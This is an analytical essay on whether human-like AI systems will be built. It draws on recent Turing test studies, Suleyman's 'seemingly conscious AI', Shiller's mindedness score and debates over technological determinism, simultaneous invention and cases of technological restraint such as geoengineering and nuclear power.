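# Whether human-like AI systems will be built, and by whom

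## What counts as human-like, and the argument that someone will build it

Human-like AI is artificial intelligence that people naturally treat as a person. It shows a stable personality, remembers earlier encounters, expresses emotion and appears to have goals. It can be software on a phone or a robot, and it need not be conscious or as capable as a human. The idea is as old as the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in typed conversation. In the 1960s people attributed human qualities to ELIZA, a chatbot that ran on simple rules.

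*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists many existing systems that imitate people, including AI girlfriends and therapists, re-created voices of the dead, and simulations of 1,052 real individuals. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Suleyman, writing as head of Microsoft's AI division, called the arrival of AI that seems conscious "inevitable and unwelcome."

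Forecasts that human-like AI will be built usually rest on the claim that companies will make person-like products because customers will pay for them. Another argument is that machines that seem like persons are possible and getting cheap, so someone will want one and build it, whether or not it is profitable. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't establish how many such machines there will be.

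### The technology

Most current candidates run on a large language model, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* as a program that learns the statistical patterns of human language from vast amounts of text and predicts the next word in a sequence. A prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. It can be a paragraph of ordinary English. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so removing it also removes the character.

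In fine-tuning, a developer continues training a model on a smaller set of examples, such as one person's messages. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the new manner persists without instructions. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on imitating particular people in which fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods that look up stored messages did better on the person's opinions.

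Someone building on a model can rent access to it or run their own copy. With API access, the builder pays a company to run the model and exchanges text with it over the internet. The company keeps the only copy and can withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Jones and Bergen (2026) had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for a follow-up in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 since their first experiments. They could still test Meta's open-weight LLaMa-3.1-405B.

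### Four separate properties

Arguments about human-like machines often conflate four properties: passing as human in conversation, social realism (whatever leads people to treat a machine as a person), human-level capability, and consciousness. Actual systems have some of these properties without the others.

GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute typed chats once Jones and Bergen gave it a character to play, but it carried nothing over from one interrogator to the next, and its personality lasted only as long as the script. Replika, a companion app, doesn't pass for human, because its users know they are talking to software. Yet Schwitzgebel (2023) observes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that some users fall in love with it, or appear to.

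AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had capability without either. It played at the level of the best humans, but only at that game. Shiller (2026) remarks in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that systems like it never created the same sense of personhood. He thinks specialised tools with little personality or agency might one day do most cognitive work.

Consciousness, meaning subjective experience, is harder to illustrate because nobody has shown that any machine has it. Suleyman says there is "zero" evidence of it in current systems. A bat can serve as the example instead. Most people accept that being a bat feels like something, though a bat can't hold a conversation or do a person's job.

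Researchers have also measured the gap between passing as human and being capable. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, comparing 37 AI systems with people on three language tasks and three vision tasks. The preprint of that work, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), found that how well a system imitated people barely correlated with its scores on ordinary measures of AI performance. A builder who wants a convincing imitation of a person therefore does not need to wait for the most capable model.

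### What recent Turing tests found

In a standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator then decides which one is. If interrogators choose the machine about half the time, they cannot tell it from a person.

Jones and Bergen published a controlled version in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 online workers from the platform Prolific, limited each game to five minutes, and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only useful background, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. In a follow-up, 205 more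 Prolific workers played 396 fifteen-minute games. The figures below are the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
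| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the real people. Interrogators can only go by their own idea of what a human is like, and a diffident teenager who types in slang may fit that idea better than many actual participants do.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

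One could object that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the persona, since the same models did much worse without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system runs on somebody's instructions, and that fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour without a prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that would take. This matters for who could build such a machine, because adding a set of written instructions raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%.

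Later tests used another language or involved people who knew the person being imitated. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, from an experiment in May 2026 that 36 people completed. Judges typed a question and saw a human's answer and a model's answer side by side. Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by having a system imitate one co-author, using ten years of that person's messages, in a test with 20 friends and colleagues. Interrogators chose the system over a friend imitating the co-author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed against the real co-author, they chose the co-author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs statistically from chance, and with so few rounds the test could have detected only a large effect.

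Speech has been the weak point. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,968 judgments of short recorded dialogues with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listeners took the machines for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The machines followed the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their flat rhythm, weak emotion and artificial manner gave them away. Those systems dated from 2025. By October 2026, the video-agent company Tavus reported that 48% of people who spoke to its *Griffin* model on live video calls thought it was a real person. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because one comes from listeners to recordings and the other from live callers, but people can no longer reliably identify a machine by its voice and face.

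### Seeming conscious, and Shiller's score

Social realism takes more than passing a fifteen-minute test, which is too short to show whether someone has a stable character. In his account of "seemingly conscious AI", Suleyman tries to list what else is needed. He means a system with all the outward signs of consciousness, whether or not it is conscious, and he names eight ingredients.

When he wrote in August 2025, AI systems already had fluent language and an empathetic personality, and he said long, accurate memory was close. Such memory has since become an ordinary product feature. Tavus lists memory among the functions it offers developers, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to people's message archives.

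Suleyman's next feature is a claim of subjective experience. The system would remember the preferences it has expressed, stay consistent with them, and describe what past conversations were like, whereas any chatbot can print the sentence "I am conscious". A sense of self would grow out of that record, and a developer could also train the system to recognise its own image. Memory and prompting are enough to start on both the claim and the sense of self, though Suleyman presents both as features a designer would still have to put together.

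The remaining ingredients are intrinsic motivation, goal-setting and autonomy. Developers trained the language models of 2025 chiefly to predict text, and Suleyman imagines adding rewards that would give an impression of desires, starting with curiosity. Planning and autonomy already exist in part. Wellyanto and colleagues cite OpenClaw as an example of agents that act on a user's behalf and adapt to the user's preferences. Such agents pursue the user's aims, whereas Suleyman's imagined system would appear to have its own.

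Suleyman sees no need for a scientific breakthrough or expensive new training. He expects API access, prompts, simple tools and ordinary code to be enough within two or three years, with most of the work open to "anyone with access to a laptop and some cloud credits." He also insists that such systems will not emerge by accident, because somebody has to assemble the parts. Olteanu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for milder cases. Models learn from human writing, so their language can make them seem human even when no designer intended it. But Suleyman is probably right that the full set of eight requires a builder.

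Shiller, of the research group Rethink Priorities, offers a way to compare systems by degree. He scores each one on five observable traits:

- desires, interests or goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to perceive and act in a complex environment, digital or physical
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence and flexibility

Each trait gets 1 for low, 2 for moderate or 3 for high. The score, which he calls mindedness, is the square of the sum divided by 225:

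mindedness = (sum of the five traits)² / 225

Since 225 is 15 squared, a system with top marks on every trait scores 1. Shiller squares the sum because he thinks the traits strengthen one another. For example, a more intelligent system can also have more agency. Squaring makes a sum of 10 count about twice as much as a sum of 7.

Shiller's "virtual friend" is a companion program that builds a lasting relationship with its user. It rates high on everything except perception and navigation, where it is moderate. Its marks add up to 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 14, so its score is 196/225, or 0.87. Shiller does not score a plain coding tool, but he says that writing code requires no ongoing personality, agency or body. Low marks on the first four traits and a high mark for intelligence would add up to 7, for a score of 49/225, or 0.22. That overstates how human-like the tool is, because a system with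 the lowest mark on every trait still gets 25/225, or 0.11. A coding agent that finds its own way around a computer could also earn a high mark for navigation, which would raise its score to 0.36 without making it a better companion.

The marks are rough judgments about appearances only, and Shiller admits that the criteria are vague. He calls high-scoring systems "digital minds" while leaving open whether they experience anything. Caviola and Saad (2025) use the term in their expert survey only for systems that do have experiences, so figures from the two works refer to different sets of systems.

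### The robot in the shopping mall

Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, imagined a machine that tests these definitions. It runs on a language model a few generations more advanced than GPT-3, a leading model of the early 2020s. It is mounted on a small vehicle with a humanoid form and has cameras, speech, an expressive face, hands, a memory and a map of the mall it patrols. It chats with shoppers, greets them by name on their next visit and says it hopes they are enjoying the shirt they bought. When a vandal comes at it with a crowbar, it cowers, calls for its friends and falls to its knees in front of a shopper, begging for protection.

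This robot does one modest job. Schwitzgebel supposes that it would "badly fail" a skilfully run Turing test, and that nearly all experts would agree it is no more conscious than a desktop computer. So it lacks three of the four properties, but it has a great deal of social realism. He argues that some shoppers would believe it was suffering and would want it to have rights.

It has the language, personality and memory on Suleyman's list, and its pleas could pass for a claim of experience. But it sets itself few goals and has instructions not to leave the area. On Shiller's scale, it might get high marks for personality and navigation and moderate marks for the rest, for a total of 12, or 0.64. That score is well above the coding tool's and some way below the virtual friend's.

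The part about the Turing test is out of date, at least for typed conversation, but this hardly affects the example, because the shopper can see that the thing is a robot and is moved anyway. The example does show that defining human-like AI as a machine that people find natural to treat as a person leaves open which people, and how many. The robot convinces some shoppers and no experts, so any claim that human-like machines will or won't exist depends on who has to be convinced, and how many of them.

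### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the argument that someone will build such a machine goes like this:

1. A human-like machine is physically possible.
2. The cost of building one is falling within reach of many people.
3. Some of those people want one for reasons other than profit.
4. Nothing stops all of them.

Therefore at least one human-like machine will exist.

The argument depends heavily on the words "those people", because the same person or group must have both the wish and the means to build the machine. A mourner who cannot afford it and a millionaire who has no interest in it would not be enough. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that someone with both will eventually try, and succeed. The fourth premise is a weaker claim than it may look, since it would still be true if laws, company rules or social disapproval stopped all but one of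 the willing builders.

The third premise deliberately leaves out profit. Companies may well build these machines first, but they could change their minds, or a government could force them to stop. The argument is meant to hold even if the market collapses.

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as human-like. If a companion app that some users love is enough, the conclusion is already true and not very interesting. If the machine must combine all eight of Suleyman's ingredients and keep a consistent character for years, the conclusion is a real prediction, and the first premise rests on his judgment that existing techniques will be enough to build such a machine. Suleyman goes from "possible" to "likely" more quickly than the four premises allow.

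If a human-like machine must be conscious, the argument does little to show that someone will build one. Schwitzgebel maintains that an AI with the moral standing of a person is possible in principle. With prompts and cloud credits, people can make a system that appears to have a mind, but philosophers dispute whether those means could ever produce more than the appearance.

The argument concludes only that someone will build a human-like machine, so one such machine would make the conclusion true. The claim that these machines will be common needs further premises about what large numbers of people will want, pay for and tolerate. Suleyman supplies one when he says that a seemingly conscious AI would be easy to reproduce "and therefore very widely distributed," but easy copying produces many copies only if many people want them. Shiller is more careful. He expects enough computing power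 for vast numbers of digital minds but adds that this does not mean anyone will choose to make them. His own projections, which run to hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, depend largely on how comfortable consumers are with person-like machines. If the public recoiled and companies made their products blander and more mechanical, those projections would fail, but a single hobbyist with a convincing companion on a home computer would still make the argument's conclusion true.

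## Whether everything possible is eventually built

If people eventually built everything that is possible, we could conclude that a human-like machine will be built from the premise that one is physically possible, without considering costs, motives or obstacles. Several writers have made similar claims. They are technological determinists to widely varying degrees, meaning that they think technology develops along a largely fixed course whatever people choose.

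### From Bostrom's conjecture to Mechanize

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most cautious version of this claim, which he called the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease," humanity will acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology." A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

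Bostrom doesn't commit to a date, an order or a route. Funding one field rather than another may produce some capabilities sooner, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive too, perhaps because general progress will have made them so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed." His view is compatible with a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened. He also warns that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

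Other people tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the idea. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic" and refers to all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That includes many machines that nobody has a use for.

The technological imperative is an older and blunter idea, which critics of technology debated in the decades after the Second World War. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that technique had come to develop by its own logic. The planner Hasan Ozbekhan objected to the habit of treating "can" as if it implied "ought". The physicist Dennis Gabor turned the rule into a forecast that what can be made will be made. Engineers could resist the sense of obligation Ozbekhan described, but Gabor's formula leaves no room for resistance. Unlike Bostrom's, it is also unconditional and not limited to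 basic capabilities.

A rule like Gabor's needs some reason why people would keep giving in to it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered one, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Competition between societies limits which technologies and institutions can survive. A society that rejects one that would make it richer or stronger must either adopt it later or lose ground to a rival that already has. Dafoe thinks this pressure may dominate across many societies and long periods, while a close study of a single laboratory or product finds people making real choices.

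The pressure to keep developing lasts only while there are rivals. In a shorter 2009 essay with the same title, Bostrom considers a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the top. Today, a country that stops developing risks invasion or forced reform by countries that carried on, but a singleton would have no outside competitor.

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate entire jobs, go furthest. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way," whatever people choose now. Bostrom, by contrast, leaves the order and the route open. The founders attribute this fixed course to hard physical constraints and unavoidable economic incentives, and they compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching the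 valley floor. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Mechanize narrows its claim when discussing technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning. There it claims only that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages," and it accepts that people can easily restrain a technology that has good substitutes. In most jobs, a capable program without a personality is a good substitute for one with a personality, and giving chatbots personalities won't give a country an overwhelming military advantage. A bland program is a poor substitute when people want companionship, but friendly software hardly gives a country an overwhelming advantage either. So Dafoe's mechanism and Mechanize's narrower claim would apply to human-like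 AI only if a person-like manner helped companies beat their competitors.

### What simultaneous invention can show

Determinists rely heavily on cases in which people independently invented the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues note that the office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. In a case from AI, they infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

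The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected such cases in their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They listed 148, by Heleo's count, and thought further research would turn up many more. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He did not claim that knowledge and tools alone are enough.

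A list of inventions that several people made independently can't establish how common they are, because nobody compiling one also counts the inventions that had a single inventor. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for rates instead and found low ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were finished. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

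Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing the same idea, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. But more people work on ideas that look important. If that raises the yearly chance to 10%, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years falls to 12%.

For famous inventions the rate is much higher. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for rival inventors of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He counted serious attempts that failed, as well as earlier descriptions that included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He found at least one rival for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 of them (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

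These figures suggest that invention depends much less on individual genius than popular history implies, but also that independent invention is less common than some determinists claim. The legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys find "almost all" significant new technologies to have had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. Potter, even with a generous definition of a rival, found none for 85 of the 190.

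A more basic problem with using double inventions to argue that everything possible gets made is that historians can find them only among things that were made. Anything possible that nobody made appears in neither Ogburn and Thomas's list nor Potter's.

A high rate of double invention is compatible with a fair number of possible inventions that nobody made. Suppose a hundred inventions are possible, two isolated teams attempt each one, and each attempt has an even chance of success. On average, both teams will succeed with 25 of the inventions, one team will succeed with 50, and neither will succeed with the last 25. A historian would find 75 inventions and no trace of the other 25. A third of the 75 would have two inventors, which is close to Potter's 38%. Real inventors don't work in isolated pairs with even chances, so the example can't be used to estimate how many inventions are missing.

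A determinist can reply that new teams can try after the first round. If two new teams tried each of the 25 missing inventions, only about six would remain, and after a few more rounds there would be almost none. This is a good reply, but it assumes that new teams keep trying, which they will do only if somebody still wants the result. Simultaneous invention is therefore strong evidence about things many people are looking for, but almost none about things nobody wants.

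### Separated societies, and Lichkovski's reply

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. On this view, societies with similar problems end up with similar solutions because a problem often has only one efficient solution.

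In a reply to Mechanize, Ilija Lichkovski objects that this list includes only the similarities. One of the two civilisations ran seafaring empires, while the other stayed on its own continent. The objection is fair, and double inventions raise the same problem, since anyone can make two societies look alike by listing only what they shared.

The First World War split researchers into two camps that could barely read each other's journals, and the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that the two camps' topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. If science followed a fixed course, they should have kept working on much the same things. The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and no American could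 help, when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge would develop in much the same way under different circumstances, but that the more specialized parts could differ.

Lichkovski's main argument is that a few people and moments have disproportionate influence. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and so may have prevented a nuclear war. If history depends on such moments, Lichkovski argues, small differences should accumulate and lead to different technological histories. Social setting also matters. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting thousands of different characters was so laborious that it never had the effect there that it had in Europe.

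A determinist can answer most of this. Bostrom's condition already covers Petrov's case, because a nuclear war that ended research would not refute the conjecture. Barnett and colleagues state no such condition, so the case does count against their claim. *Human agency at stake*, a colleague's response to Lichkovski, uses movable type as evidence for the determinist side. It argues that two societies invented movable type, that the delay depended on local circumstances, and that the Chinese script now appears on screens as easily as the Latin alphabet. The colleague accepts that history determines when a technology takes off and who benefits from it, but thinks the technology itself comes sooner or later.

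The colleague and Lichkovski are partly arguing about different things. The colleague's point is about whether a technology will appear at all, while Lichkovski's is about how much it will be used. Movable type supports both, since it existed in China long before printing transformed Europe. The colleague's point is the relevant one for the claim that at least one human-like machine will exist. Lichkovski's would be a stronger objection to a forecast that such machines will be everywhere by a certain date.

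Other critics of Mechanize deny that the future must resemble the past in this respect. Kulveit grants that humanity coordinates badly today but argues that it could improve, and that a civilisation with intentions of its own could choose which technologies to develop. The Cosmos Institute calls belief in inevitability closer to faith than to a law, since people have steered technology before. Both replies are most convincing for technologies that only large organisations can build, because a government can find those organisations and negotiate with them. Preventing every hobbyist from building something takes much more coordination.

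### Whether "eventually" makes the thesis irrefutable

Bostrom says his conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop, however long people work on it. Or people might be able to develop some capability but never do so, even though research continues.

The conjecture has a clear meaning, but no observation could show it to be false. If a critic names a technology that hasn't been built, a believer can answer that it is still early. Bostrom gives a version of this answer in his shorter essay, where he asks people who doubt that certain technologies will arrive whether they mean not in fifty years, or two hundred, or "Ten thousand years?" If research ended with the technology still unbuilt, that wouldn't refute the conjecture either, because it only applies if research continues.

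That may be acceptable in an essay on the very long-term future, but it is not much help to someone who wants to know whether a human-like machine will exist in ten years. For that, a determinist needs some idea of how long inventions usually take to appear once they are possible. Potter tried to find out in 2026 by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the earliest date at which each of a set of inventions could plausibly have appeared. According to the excerpt in (Roughly) Daily, 107 of the 166 inventions with an estimate (64%) appeared no more than 50 years after that date. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes the results as reassuring evidence that most useful technologies appear quite soon after they become possible. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until there was an engine powerful enough for its weight.

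"Quite soon" overstates the speed, since more than a third of the inventions took over half a century. The dates are also a language model's estimates, and the sample again leaves out anything that nobody has invented yet. If Potter could include an invention that has been possible for 300 years and still doesn't exist, the average delay would be longer. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford suggests one reason for such gaps. In his model, an invention won't happen unless it is technically possible and has a market.

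A prediction that something will be built is easier to test if it includes a date. In August 2025, Suleyman forecast seemingly conscious AI within two or three years. If nobody has built it by the end of the decade, even though capable models are cheap, his forecast will look wrong. Bostrom's conjecture can't be tested this way because it has no deadline.

### One design among many

Even if Bostrom is right, it may not follow that anyone will build a human-like machine. His conjecture concerns important basic capabilities, such as flight, whereas an aircraft with flapping wings and feathers is only one of many possible designs for flying. People could likewise develop artificial intelligence in full without giving it a name, a temperament and a fear of being switched off. Clancy's image of the tree supports the same conclusion, because particular designs are the twigs, which differ from one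 history to another.

The objection is right that the conjecture alone does not show that human-like AI will be built. But it overlooks how little developers would have to add to a capable assistant to make it human-like. Fluent language, long memory, planning and tool use are all useful in a plain assistant, so developers have been adding them. Once a model has them, much of the human-like character is a matter of instructions. Suleyman expects builders to write most of it in plain English in the prompt, which is how Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 its persona. Unlike putting feathers on an aeroplane, which would require a new airframe, giving a chatbot a personality may take only a new paragraph in its prompt.

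This is close to Bostrom's point that general progress can make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. He was explaining how basic capabilities arrive, but the reasoning also applies to designs, provided that someone makes the effort.

Clancy's doubts about twigs are also weaker here than they first seem. Ideas that go undiscovered for decades are mostly ones whose importance nobody recognised in advance. People have imagined machines that seem like persons for as long as the field has existed, so no one has to discover the idea by chance.

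Some human-like features add less cost than others. Personality and manner cost almost nothing, but an appearance of having desires of its own might require a developer to train the system with new rewards, as Suleyman imagines, and a robot body requires hardware. Low cost also only removes a reason not to build such a machine, so the answer to the objection depends on the premise that somebody wants one. The argument now rests on cheap parts and on people wanting many different things, and no longer on a law of technological history.

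### Suleyman's "inevitable and unwelcome"

Suleyman thinks someone could build a seemingly conscious AI within a few years. He concludes, "Given the context of AI development right now, that means it's also likely."

Possibility doesn't imply likelihood in general, so his conclusion depends on the first half of that sentence. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that each of the separate abilities makes AI more useful, so companies have good reason to develop them for ordinary products, and a wide variety of people will then be able to combine them. That is a reasonable case for expecting the abilities to be available. For the last step, he only predicts that "some people" will create such systems. Since he also rules out their arising by accident, the forecast depends on what people will want to do, and the essay contains little evidence about that.

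He also varies in how sure he is that seemingly conscious AI will arrive. He calls its arrival "likely" in one place and "inevitable" in another, and later discusses what will follow "if" it arrives. His reasons support "likely" rather than "inevitable".

He calls it inevitable, yet he asks people not to build it. He wants AI companies to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious, and he wants the industry to agree on a norm that such systems are undesirable. He suggests that developers build in moments that break the illusion, and that the law might require this. This looks at first like a contradiction, since asking people to avoid the inevitable seems pointless.

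The two positions are consistent if they concern different things. Someone will almost certainly commit arson next year, but it still makes sense to ask each person not to, because the number of fires depends on how many people listen. Similarly, it may be inevitable that somebody will build a seemingly conscious AI, but whether hundreds of millions of people use one may still depend on companies like Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of Suleyman's proposals fit this reading, since they address the companies with the largest audiences. Delay could also be worthwhile, and even Barnett and colleagues think barriers can achieve it.

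Other parts of the essay fit less well. Suleyman calls seemingly conscious AI "something to avoid", and if he means that there should be none at all, he can't also hold that its arrival is inevitable. He also expects easy copying to spread it very widely. If one system is certain to appear and will then spread automatically, the norm he asks for could prevent very little. To make the essay consistent, he would have to give up either the word "inevitable" or the weaker claim that easy copying leads to wide use.

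Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable, so they see only a choice between hastening it and waiting for others to bring it about, and they choose to hasten it. But the fact that a technology will arrive is not in itself a reason to help build it, so they also argue separately that automation is desirable. Suleyman too thinks seemingly conscious AI will arrive, but he asks for restraint because he thinks it would be harmful.

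Forecasts like these can affect what people build. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that most scholars think society shapes technology, while politicians and AI developers talk about AI as a force acting on society from outside. It mentions the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter helped start the American bomb project, which aimed to beat a German effort that was never sustained. Fear of an enemy drove that race, and nobody has a comparable reason to hurry to build a seemingly conscious companion. However, Suleyman's warning lists the parts a builder would need.

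## Technologies that were possible and were not built

Three collections from 2022 and 2023 list technologies that people could have had but delayed or passed up, which lists of simultaneous inventions leave out. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts compiled one, her colleagues there began a second, and Matthijs Maas, then working on AI governance at Cambridge, compiled the third. All of them wanted to know whether people could slow down dangerous AI, so they had reason to look for cases where restraint had worked.

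### What the collections count as restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten technologies, drawn from Grace's general knowledge. She includes a technology if she guesses that it has substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics have made research or uptake drastically slower than it could be. The list therefore includes some widely used technologies, such as nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food. Her most striking example is vaccines against strep A bacteria. The US drug regulator banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of the infection. She is less sure about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which may not be very useful.

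AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* used a stricter test. Somebody must have had reason to expect a large gain from a technology and given it up because of ethical concerns or the harm it would do to others. A company that drops a product because it expects to lose money doesn't count. The researchers brainstormed, asked around and searched the literature for candidates, then picked promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that they investigated and eleven more that they thought plausible but hadn't looked into.

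The broadest survey is Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, but he also includes delays and projects that people abandoned after development. By his count, the survey has about 160 candidate cases. He gives each a subjective rating for how strong the restraint was and how well the case carries over to advanced AI, and he says that many still need much more analysis.

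Some of these cases don't involve a decision. Apparently nobody thought of the flying shuttle, introduced in 1733, during the first five thousand years of weaving. The English neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are closer to restraint. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb never got past the design stage.

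So 160 is not the number of technologies that people chose not to build. None of the three collections can show how often people hold back, either, because the compilers looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that people built without hesitation. The collections can only show that restraint happens and suggest what it depends on.

### How much people gave up

The AI Impacts cases are the most useful for judging how much temptation people can resist, because Jeffrey Heninger, their main author, tried to estimate the value of each. The largest is geoengineering by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

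Scientists held back geoengineering mainly by not studying it. Until 2006 the subject was taboo, and they published one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent researcher, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. But Heninger counts two attempts to test stratospheric spraying outdoors between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the technology, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Governments did not want to deploy something that nobody had tested outdoors. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) mentions "just a handful of small-scale outdoor experiments" in geoengineering as a whole.

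However, a single country would gain far less than the worldwide trillions. Heninger estimates that a large country's net gain would be only about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide figure. Some people also doubt that there is so much to gain. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, and questions whether even research is wise.

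Some countries have chosen not to use nuclear power, while others rely on it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites a study which found that shutting half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The shutdowns saved about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

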